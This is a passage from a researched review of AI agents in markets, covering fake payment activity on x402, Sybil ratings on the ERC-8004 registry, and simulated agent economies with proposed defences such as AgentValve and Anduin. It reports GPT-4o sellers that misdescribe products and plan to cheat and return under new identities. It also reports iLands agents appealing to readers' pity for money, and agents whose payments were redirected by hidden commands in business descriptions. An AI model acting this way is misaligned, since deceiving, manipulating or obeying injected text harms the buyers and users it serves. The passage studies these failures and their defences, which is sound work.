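On 1 January 2026 Coinbase, the largest facilitator, began charging for each payment. The number of payments on Base fell from 43 million in December to about 12 million in January. We would expect such a drop if many payments had been worth making only when they were free, but some of the large groups were also shutting down around then, and Ling and colleagues can't separate the two effects.

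The earlier growth came from fewer addresses paying more often, not from new customers. Between October and December 2025, the number of paying addresses fell from 175,234 to 46,791, while the average number of payments per address rose from 23 to 920.

None of this proves that a particular operator wanted a higher ranking. Some early activity came from speculation instead. The jump in October 2025 coincided with the launch of PING, a token that people could get by making x402 payments, and Hodge attributes much of the volume in late 2025 to this kind of speculation.

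### Scripts or agents?

In the clearest case of fake activity on x402, three addresses paid themselves 27 million times over about two weeks in November 2025, or roughly 20 times a second. They stopped within two seconds of one another, which suggests that one person or company controlled all three. A short script could have made these payments without AI. An AI agent could have written or started such a script, but there is no evidence that one did.

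Ling and colleagues also compared the times of day at which addresses made payments. Their measure is zero for an address that is equally active at all hours and rises as activity concentrates in part of the day. Among addresses with at least 50 payments, the median was 0.08 for the fictitious group, 0.12 for the internal groups, and 0.79 for customers of advertised services. The customers' payments probably followed somebody's working day, whether that person was making the requests or giving tasks to an agent. The other groups' even activity is typical of a script, but an agent working around the clock would also produce it.

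Hodge used two tests to try to estimate how much of the $25.6 million came from agents. An address passes the permissive test if its payments varied in amount and averaged less than a dollar. To pass the strict test, it must also have kept up this pattern for months, and must either have paid more than one seller or appear in a public registry of agents. Addresses that passed the permissive test paid 7.5% of the money, or about $1.9 million, and those that passed the strict test paid 0.6%, or about $154,000.

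Both tests assume that agents try different services while scripts repeat the same purchase. Hodge acknowledges that this assumption would exclude an agent that always uses one service. Dan could pass the permissive test by having his script vary the price. Registration in a public registry isn't strong evidence either, because people can register agents that do nothing.

The x402 evidence therefore suggests that people running scripts made the self-payments. It isn't enough to tell whether scripts or agents working for customers were behind the activity of lnpay and the Polygon addresses. None of these studies identifies an agent that discovered the value of fake payments by itself.

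### A registry for agents

The registry in Hodge's strict test is ERC-8004, a standard that lets AI agents find and assess agents they don't know. It opened on Ethereum on 29 January 2026 and on the BNB Smart Chain and Base blockchains a few days later. Registering an agent creates an NFT, which can link to a file describing the agent and its services. A separate registry stores ratings, and anyone except the agent's owner or authorized operators can submit one. The standard also provides for independent checks of agents' work, but nobody had put that part into use by May.

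*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) collected all registrations and ratings on the three blockchains up to 13 May 2026.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file that lists a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Reviewers flagged as Sybils | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
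| Rated agents with no ratings left after removing flagged ones | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of submitting a rating | 5.5 cents | 0.42 cents | 0.27 cents |

Xiong and colleagues call the services "live" in their summary, but they checked only that a valid file listed at least one service. The share of agents with a working service is probably lower. When Ling and colleagues contacted 910 web addresses that advertised x402 services on Base, only 52% returned a payment request.

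Many empty registrations may be harmless, because some people reserve a name before building anything and some platforms register agents for their users. An account linked to Nookplot, one such platform, received 6,975 registrations and passed nearly all of them on to different addresses. There are also signs of farming. On BNB Smart Chain, about 5% of agents with a usable description advertised collecting rewards or completing tasks to earn them.

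### The price of a reputation

The simplest way to read an agent's reputation is to average its ratings, but one reviewer can move that average as far as they like. If an agent has *n* ratings with a mean of *m*, a new rating of

*v* = (*n* + 1)*τ* − *nm*

changes the mean to *τ*. Suppose an agent has four ratings that average 60. A single rating of 5 × 90 − 4 × 60 = 210 raises the average to 90. The registry accepts this because it sets no 100-point scale and allows values up to 10³⁸.

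If users ignore ratings above 100, the attacker needs more ratings. The number is *n*(*τ* − *m*)/(100 − *τ*), rounded up. In this example, that is 12 ratings, which would cost about three cents in total on Base. For the median agent with ratings on such a scale, one rating of 100 was enough to bring the average to 90.

Xiong and colleagues compare this cost with the payments agents had received. The median agent on Base with traceable payments had received 70 cents, about 259 times the cost of a rating. That isn't the profit from a false rating, which would earn money only if someone chose the agent because of its score. The study doesn't measure whether anyone did. The standard warns users not to average ratings from unknown reviewers, and its averaging function requires them to choose whose ratings to include.

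Unusual ratings aren't always dishonest. Of the 764 ratings above 100 on Base, 730 were labeled "revenues" and seem to be dollar amounts. A program that averaged them with ordinary scores would get a meaningless result even if every reviewer was honest.

### How the study flagged reviewers

Xiong and colleagues looked for Sybils by finding the address that first sent each reviewer the currency needed for network fees. If A funded B and B funded C, they placed B and C in the same group. They flagged reviewers who shared a funder in this way, including across blockchains.

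This rule can group strangers together. Ruth and Dan could appear related because they bought ether at the same exchange, or because the same company set up their wallets. Xiong and colleagues exclude funders that are programs on the blockchain, but exchanges and companies can also use ordinary addresses. Ling and colleagues are more cautious, setting exchanges aside and saying that common funding alone never proves common control.

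The rule can also miss Sybils. On Base, one operator used a program to fund 80 reviewers. Each reviewer gave ten agents a score of 100, and 79 of the reviewers then made no further transactions. The rule would not have linked them because a program had supplied the money. Xiong and colleagues found the group through a separate investigation.

The percentages are also based on very different numbers of reviewers. On BNB Smart Chain, 59.2% is 45 of 76 addresses. One group of 20 addresses wrote 21,863 ratings of 312 agents, about three quarters of all ratings on that blockchain. Whatever the rule's error rate, those ratings would be hard to explain as the independent opinions of 20 people.

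These reviewers may not all have been trying to promote agents. On Ethereum, removing flagged ratings lowered scores by a median of 11 points among agents that still had other ratings, as we would expect if the flagged reviewers had been inflating them. But on BNB Smart Chain it raised scores by a median of 9.1 points, and on Base it made almost no difference. The 20 reviewers on BNB Smart Chain gave a score of 70 almost three quarters of the time, which would be an odd choice if they were trying to promote agents. Some groups may have been attacking competitors, testing software or running an automated rating service.

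Most ratings give other users no reason to believe that the reviewer ever dealt with the agent. On each blockchain, at least 98.7% of ratings came without evidence of a payment or a completed task. On Base, 94% of reviewers had never made the kind of USDC payment that x402 uses, though they could have paid in other ways or tested a free service.

The evidence again suggests that the optimizers were people running scripts. Of the 80 reviewers on Base, 56 followed exactly the same sequence: they made eight transactions, gave ten ratings and then stopped. An AI agent could have designed that routine, but nothing in the ledger suggests that one did. Although the registry lists AI agents, the reviewers in these groups may not have included any.

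### Agents that ask for money

A platform called iLands offers better evidence of agents choosing their own tactics, though not of a successful exploit. Each agent has a name, a profile and a balance of what the company calls tokens, which pay for its computing. The founder values 1,000 tokens at about $1. Agents can earn more tokens by selling services or creative work.

Tangermann (2026) reports in *AI Has Learned to Panhandle* that the news site Futurism received more than a dozen emails from iLands agents in six weeks. Many asked to be paid for articles, and one scheme offered the chance to name any street on Earth. An agent called Yun, whose profile picture resembled a child, wrote that it had been trying for two weeks to earn its first $20 outside the platform, and that its shrinking balance made looking for work "a survival mechanic for me".

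The danger was smaller than the email made it seem. According to the founder, an average agent uses about 230 tokens a day, so $20 would pay for almost three months. An agent that runs out can recover.

Yun appears to have adapted to what it found. It told Futurism that it had not approached one publication because that publication had a policy against AI-written submissions. This fits the loop in Reid and colleagues' definition better than anything in the x402 or ERC-8004 records. People created the shortage of tokens, but an agent may have decided whom to contact and how to ask.

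Even so, the emails don't show that the agents discovered begging independently. The platform's instructions might have recommended outside work or described running out of tokens as a threat to survival. Agents built on the same model might also have produced similar appeals without copying one another, as Anthropic's agents did when they named their branches. An owner could have suggested the wording or chosen the picture. Finding out would require the agents' instructions and logs.

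The agents also may not have been gaming anything. Offering to write an article for money is the kind of work iLands encourages, even if Futurism didn't want it. Appealing to a reader's pity with a childlike face is closer to gaming, because it could raise an agent's income without providing anything useful. The appeal doesn't seem to have worked for Yun, whose service had attracted no orders in 26 days.

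## AI agents in markets: experiments and proposed safeguards

Researchers who build a simulated market have every instruction the agents received and a log of every step they took, both of which were missing from the iLands emails. They can also rerun the market with a different model or rule. Karten, Crow and Jin (2026) built two such markets for *Agent Bazaar*. They used one to test whether competing sellers drive each other out of business, and the other to test whether buyers can spot a seller with many identities.

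### A price war among five firms

In the first market, five firms sell the same product for 365 simulated days. A language model runs each firm, setting its price and deciding how much stock to buy each day. Stock costs $1 a unit. Each firm starts with $500 and pays $2 a day in overheads, plus a daily tax of 5% of its cash. About 30 customers arrive each day, look at one, three or five firms depending on the version of the experiment, and buy from the cheapest they see. A firm that runs out of money leaves the market permanently.

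If the firms share the customers equally, each sells six units a day and must charge at least $1.33 to cover its overheads. When customers compared three firms, the result depended on the model.

| Model running the firms | Firms that went bankrupt | Final average price |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 87% | $3.42 |
| GPT 5.4 | 67% | $3.69 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | $1.94 |

The firms run by Gemini undercut one another until prices fell below cost, though nobody had told them to start a price war. The survivor then raised its price. Each row of the table comes from only three runs, or 15 firms in total.

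Karten and colleagues then instructed some firms to keep their prices above cost and never follow competitors' price cuts. When each customer saw only one firm, instructing three of the five firms was enough to keep bankruptcies at or below 20% for every model. When customers compared three firms, the instructions did not help GPT 5.4. Over 80% of firms failed when three were instructed, compared with 67% when none were. When customers saw all five prices, more than 65% of firms failed even if every firm had the instructions.

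The researchers conclude that showing customers more prices makes undercutting worse, but the market's rules would cause many of these bankruptcies even if no firm sold below cost. If every customer sees every price, the cheapest firm makes all the sales. A firm that neither buys nor sells still pays overheads and tax, and runs out of cash on day 51. So even if five firms all set sensible prices, four would go bankrupt unless they matched prices exactly or took turns being the cheapest.

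### Twelve car dealers, some of them fake

In the second market, 12 sellers offer used cars to 12 buyers over 50 rounds. The best cars are worth $50,000 and poor ones $5,000. A buyer sees five listings at a time, each with a description, a price and the seller's reputation, and learns the car's true condition only after paying. One dishonest operator controls three, six or nine of the sellers, and these fake sellers always describe poor cars as better ones. Someone who pays $42,500 for a poor car described as mint loses $37,500. When fewer than 30% of a fake seller's last ten votes are positive, the operator replaces it with a new seller whose reputation starts at 80%.

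Karten and colleagues assigned this behaviour by giving the operator its identities, its poor cars and its rule for replacing sellers, so the experiment can't show whether a model would use Sybils unprompted. Only the price war fits the word "emergent", which they apply to both market failures.

The buyers in the experiment did fairly well against fake sellers. When nine of the 12 sellers were fake, the fakes collected only 10% to 17% of the revenue. Buyers also became more cautious, making about six purchases a round instead of the ten they made when three sellers were fake. In the version with six fakes, telling buyers to check each price against the description and the seller's reputation cut the fakes' share of revenue by roughly another 30%.

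### Training a better trader

Instructions failed in the harder markets, so the researchers used reinforcement learning to train Qwen 3.5 9B, a small open model, in both markets against fixed copies of its original version. In the price war, the survival rate rose from 21% to 87% and prices settled near $2. Survival among untrained firms in the same markets rose from 0% to 68%, because the trained firms no longer undercut them. The gain in the car market was smaller. The trained buyer detected 92% of fake sellers, up from 88%, although it faced more of them by the end.

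To compare models, Karten and colleagues calculate an Economic Alignment Score between 0 and 1:

score = ¼ [(1 − *b*)(1 − *σ*) + *d*(1 − *φ*) + *m* + *π*]

Here *b* is the bankruptcy rate, *σ* is how much prices fluctuate, *d* is the share of Sybils detected, *φ* is the rate of deceptive purchases, *m* is the market's survival rate and *π* is profit. The score scales each part by the best model's result, so adding a model can change the other models' scores. Training raised Qwen's score from 0.47 to 0.79, the highest of 20 models. Hermes 3, which is 45 times larger, scored 0.72, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.60 and GPT 5.4 scored 0.38.

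The ranking favours the trained model, which had practised in the markets that produced the scores. The score also counts bankruptcies twice and ignores the prices that customers pay, because its "welfare" part, *m*, is a survival rate. Five firms that agreed to charge triple would score very well, with stable prices, high profits and no bankruptcies. The trained firms' price of $2 was already 50% above the $1.33 they needed. A firm that holds its price whatever its competitors do may be preventing a crash or supporting a cartel. The researchers cite Vending-Bench Arena, a contest between AI-run businesses in which leading models effectively formed price cartels.

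### Sellers who are free to lie

*Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing whether agents find exploits by themselves. It simulates online shopping with ten sellers and ten buyers, all using GPT-4o, a 2024 model, who trade for ten rounds. A good product costs $4 to make and sells for $8, and a poor one costs $2 and sells for $3. Each seller can spend $18 a round on production. Four good products, honestly described, earn a profit of $16, while nine poor ones described as good earn $54.

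When buyers' ratings were the only restraint, sellers passed off poor products as good in about 46 of the 357 sales in an average run. The researchers also questioned the sellers about their plans. All the sellers intended to cheat near the end of the run, when ratings would no longer matter, and 63% showed an intention to escape a bad reputation by returning under a new identity. The sellers brought up this tactic themselves, whereas the researchers had built it into the used-car market.

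However, the deception wasn't entirely the sellers' own idea. They were instructed to maximise profit and told they could "advertise any quality regardless of your actual product quality". A stated plan is also weaker evidence than an action. The ratings had little chance to work because the buyers had so much money that they bought everything on offer. A seller that cared only about profit would have cheated on every sale, so a rate of 13% shows considerable restraint.

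Lei and colleagues then let sellers attach a warrant to a product. The seller deposits $8 to back a claim of good quality, and loses the deposit if a buyer pays $1 to challenge the claim and proves it false. If buyers challenge a false claim with probability *p*, cheating earns 6 − 8*p* dollars per sale, which is less than the honest $4 once *p* exceeds one quarter. The average number of fakes fell to 14 in 462 sales, and both buyers and sellers ended up better off. But warrants were optional, and buyers also bought products without them, so sellers could have kept cheating without risk by not offering a warrant. The improvement is therefore as much evidence about GPT-4o's habits as about the incentive. When the researchers told sellers that a price war was reducing their profits, there were eight fakes per run with warrants and about ten without, a difference well within the variation between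 runs.

### The first offer usually wins

Agents that buy on someone's behalf can also give sellers a measure to exploit, such as the order in which offers arrive. *Magentic Marketplace*, a Microsoft project (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), simulated up to 100 customers and 300 businesses. The customers' agents searched for restaurants or contractors, exchanged messages with the businesses' agents, received offers and paid. They accepted the first offer to arrive 60% to 100% of the time. In most cases they almost never accepted the third offer, and in the most balanced case they accepted it 13% of the time. When agents received 100 search results instead of three, customers' gains fell by 4% with GPT-4o and by 65% with Claude Sonnet 4.

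A business facing such customers would gain more by answering faster than by improving its food. It could also answer under many names. If three equally quick restaurants compete, each has a one in three chance of being first. If one replies from 40 identities, its chance rises to 40 in 42, or 95%.

Bansal and colleagues did not test that tactic, but they wrote deceptive descriptions for some businesses, with fake awards, invented reviews or hidden commands to choose that business. Claude Sonnet 4.5 ignored nearly all of them, but hidden commands often redirected every payment by GPT-4o and two small open models. The agents could not learn from one purchase to the next, so the study shows which tricks work on them but not whether a business's agent would discover those tricks.

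### Change the market or change the agents?

*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by Google DeepMind researchers, proposes a "sandbox economy", a set of markets designed for AI agents, with controlled links to the human economy. The agents might have their own currency. If two people's assistants are trying to book the same holiday room, for example, one could give way in return for currency to spend on something its user cares about more. Regulation and some human oversight would govern exchanges between this currency and ordinary money.

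The best argument for such a boundary is that AI agents may act too fast for people to step in, so the protection has to be in place beforehand. In the 2010 "flash crash", automated trading apparently set off a sudden collapse in US share prices. A market's rules also apply to every agent that trades there, whoever built it.

But Tomašev and colleagues concede that a completely sealed market would be useless. They also concede that no single participant controls how open the market is, because that depends on everyone who connects an agent to it. This makes a boundary hard to agree on and maintain. Any opening also gives people a reason to game the rules inside, because an agent currency that they can exchange for dollars is a token, and farming it can be profitable. If the designers limited how much each agent could exchange per day, Dan would register 40 agents to get around the limit.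 If they charged an exchange fee, as Axie did with bAXS, honest users who needed cash would pay it too. The proposal includes no test of any of this.

A company can train its own agent without anyone else's agreement, and the agent takes what it has learned into every market. The price-war experiment supports this approach. When customers compared three prices, all of the firms run by Claude Sonnet stayed solvent with no change to the rules. Trained firms run by Qwen also protected untrained ones.

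The weakness of training as a safeguard is that nobody can train other people's agents. Reid and colleagues distinguish systems that one organisation governs, systems where several organisations share rules, and open environments with no central authority. In open environments, companies that deploy agents cannot impose many of the necessary controls themselves. A trained agent that holds its price at $2 in an open market loses customers to an untrained one that charges $1.90, and its owner may then replace it. Karten and colleagues write that their model kept markets stable even when outnumbered, but in the training stage they cite, stabilising firms were a majority, three out of five. The model's opponents also never changed their strategy in response.

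Training and rules suit different problems. Most firms lose money in a price war, so their owners have some reason to want better-behaved agents, but Dan has no reason to train his agents to stop using Sybils. Training can make his victims more careful, but limiting what he gains from extra identities requires a rule that also applies to him.

### Why 1,000 accounts can be worth no more than one

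Fake ratings in the ERC-8004 registry cost only cents, and an average gives each as much weight as a real one. Another kind of reputation system counts a rating only if the rater is connected to you through people you already trust.

Suppose Ruth trusts Lena with up to $50 and Omar with up to $8. Dan has 1,000 addresses. Lena has dealt with one of them and trusts it with $10, and Omar trusts another with $15. Dan uses each address to declare $1 million of trust in all the others.

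Each of these links works like a pipe that can carry up to that many dollars. The maximum flow is the most money that can travel from Ruth to one of Dan's addresses through all the pipes at once.

| Route | Ruth's link | Link to Dan's addresses | Most that can pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through Lena | $50 | $10 | $10 |
| Through Omar | $8 | $15 | $8 |
| Both | | | $18 |

No address of Dan's can receive more than $18 from Ruth, because removing two links, Lena's $10 link to Dan and Ruth's $8 link to Omar, would cut Ruth off from all his addresses. The maximum flow always equals the smallest total capacity of links whose removal separates the two ends (the max-flow min-cut theorem). If Dan opens another 1,000 addresses, they lie behind the same two links, so the limit is still $18.

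Dan's addresses also share the limit, so if Ruth pays $18 to one of them, she has none of it left for the others until the system records how that purchase went. All the honest people together can have at most $25 at risk, the sum of Lena's and Omar's links to Dan's group. To raise that total, Dan has to persuade another honest person to trust him, or get Lena or Omar to trust him more.

### AgentValve: a limit on payments

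*AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) turns this idea into a check that a blockchain program runs before an agent's payment. The buyer submits one or more routes of trust to the seller. If the routes have enough capacity, the program makes the payment and reserves that capacity so no other payment can use it. If the buyer is satisfied, it releases the reservation and gains a direct link to the seller, worth as much as the payment. A complaint permanently destroys the reserved trust along the whole route. If the buyer reports nothing before a deadline, the trust becomes available again.

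Zhang and colleagues prove that the money honest agents could lose to cheats at any moment never exceeds the trust they extend to the cheats' group. In their tests, adding 10,000 Sybils did not change this limit. Two simpler rules, one based on the number of good ratings and the other on reported trade, would have authorised 10,000 times as much.

The guarantee doesn't limit losses over time. If Dan cheats a buyer who fails to notice before the deadline, the trust returns and he can cheat again. Dan could also pose as a buyer and make false complaints to destroy trust between honest people. The system limits this damage to a multiple of what he has paid honest sellers. If routes may have up to six links, he could destroy at most $500 of trust after paying $100. But the calculation ignores refunds, so the attack might cost him much less than $100.

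The system also needs TrustRoots, participants whom everyone can rely on from the start. A new seller gets its first link by paying a non-refundable fee equal to the trust it receives, so a $20 fee allows $20 in unsettled sales. A cheat therefore pays as much for the link as he could steal through it at one time. Honest newcomers must pay the same fee before making a sale, which is hardest on those with little money, as with the entry fees that Friedman and Resnick discussed. New buyers can make a first purchase through a TrustRoot without this fee.

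Refused payments are the larger problem for now. Zhang and colleagues built a network from real transfers between 1,055 owners of registered agents on Ethereum. Fewer than 2% of the possible pairs of payer and recipient had any route between them. The researchers tried 100 payments of at most about $12 between connected pairs, and only 50 went through, even with the most generous limits on routes. Nearly all payments succeeded in an artificial network with many more links, so the problem might shrink if agents traded more widely.

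### Anduin: a ranking based on past payments

In *Anduin* (2026), Ramji, Zeng and colleagues at Circle, which issues USDC, use flow to recommend sellers instead of blocking payments. They studied 66.1 million x402 payments made between March and August 2026, worth $6.1 million in total. The median payment was one cent, while AgentValve's check costs 4 to 21 cents for even the simplest route.

The system infers trust from payments, so nobody has to declare it. If Ruth's agent already buys data from a shop, the system checks where else that shop's customers spend money. Dan can get his own shop onto Ruth's list only by creating customers who also pay the shop she uses. Suppose his 1,000 addresses pay that shop $5 in total and pay his shop $1 million. His rating can't exceed 5, because the $5 is his shop's only link to Ruth. Ramji and colleagues prove that this limit holds for any number of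 addresses, assuming that Dan controls none of the shops Ruth already uses and that no honest customer has paid his shop.

The strictest version of the rating left several sellers tied for 78% of buyers, so the researchers prefer a looser version that stays within the same limit. They tested it on 813 buyers who later tried an established seller for the first time, and calculated how much an attacker would have to spend to top all 813 lists.

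| Ranking method | Buyer's next new seller ranked first | Cost of topping every list |
|---|---|---|
| Number of customers in common | 23.2% | $358 |
| Anduin's preferred version | 22.8% | $8,259 |
| Anduin's strictest version | 4.8% | $4,673 |

The preferred version predicts about as well as a simple count of shared customers and costs 23 times as much to manipulate. But an attacker can choose his victims, and topping the largest buyer's list would cost only $291, although that buyer had spent $12,612 in 90 days. The attacker also receives the services he pays for and may have a use for them.

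Predicting where a buyer will spend next doesn't necessarily identify a good seller. Some payments in these data may not even reflect a buyer's choice, because much of the x402 activity that other researchers traced was between addresses with a common operator. Ramji and colleagues removed only payments that an address made to itself. Their 813 buyers are also only 0.6% of the buyers in the 90-day period they used for ratings.

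Honest newcomers pay no fee under Anduin, but they may have trouble finding trading partners. A buyer sees no rating for a new seller until that seller attracts a customer who also uses one of the buyer's existing sellers, and a buyer with no history gets no recommendations. The researchers suggest that new buyers start from a list of approved sellers, but this reintroduces the central authority that an open market was supposed to avoid.

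### From simulation to real markets

The evidence for the price-holding instructions, the wary buyers and the trained Qwen model comes entirely from simulation. The evidence for warrants is slightly stronger, since Lei and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which warrants reduced cheating by AI sellers who faced human buyers. Zhang and colleagues ran AgentValve on a private copy of Ethereum's software with simulated payments and attacks. Anduin's predictions used real purchases, but its attackers were simulated, and the buyers had never seen its rankings.

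That last difference matters because a ranking that directs real money gives sellers a reason to look for cheaper attacks. Dan could, for example, bribe honest customers by offering people who already use Ruth's shop $1.10 back for every dollar they spend at his. Each dollar of flow would cost him ten cents, and Anduin's proof wouldn't apply because honest customers would really have paid him. AgentValve's limit would still hold, but it would rise with every bribed customer who reported a satisfactory purchase.
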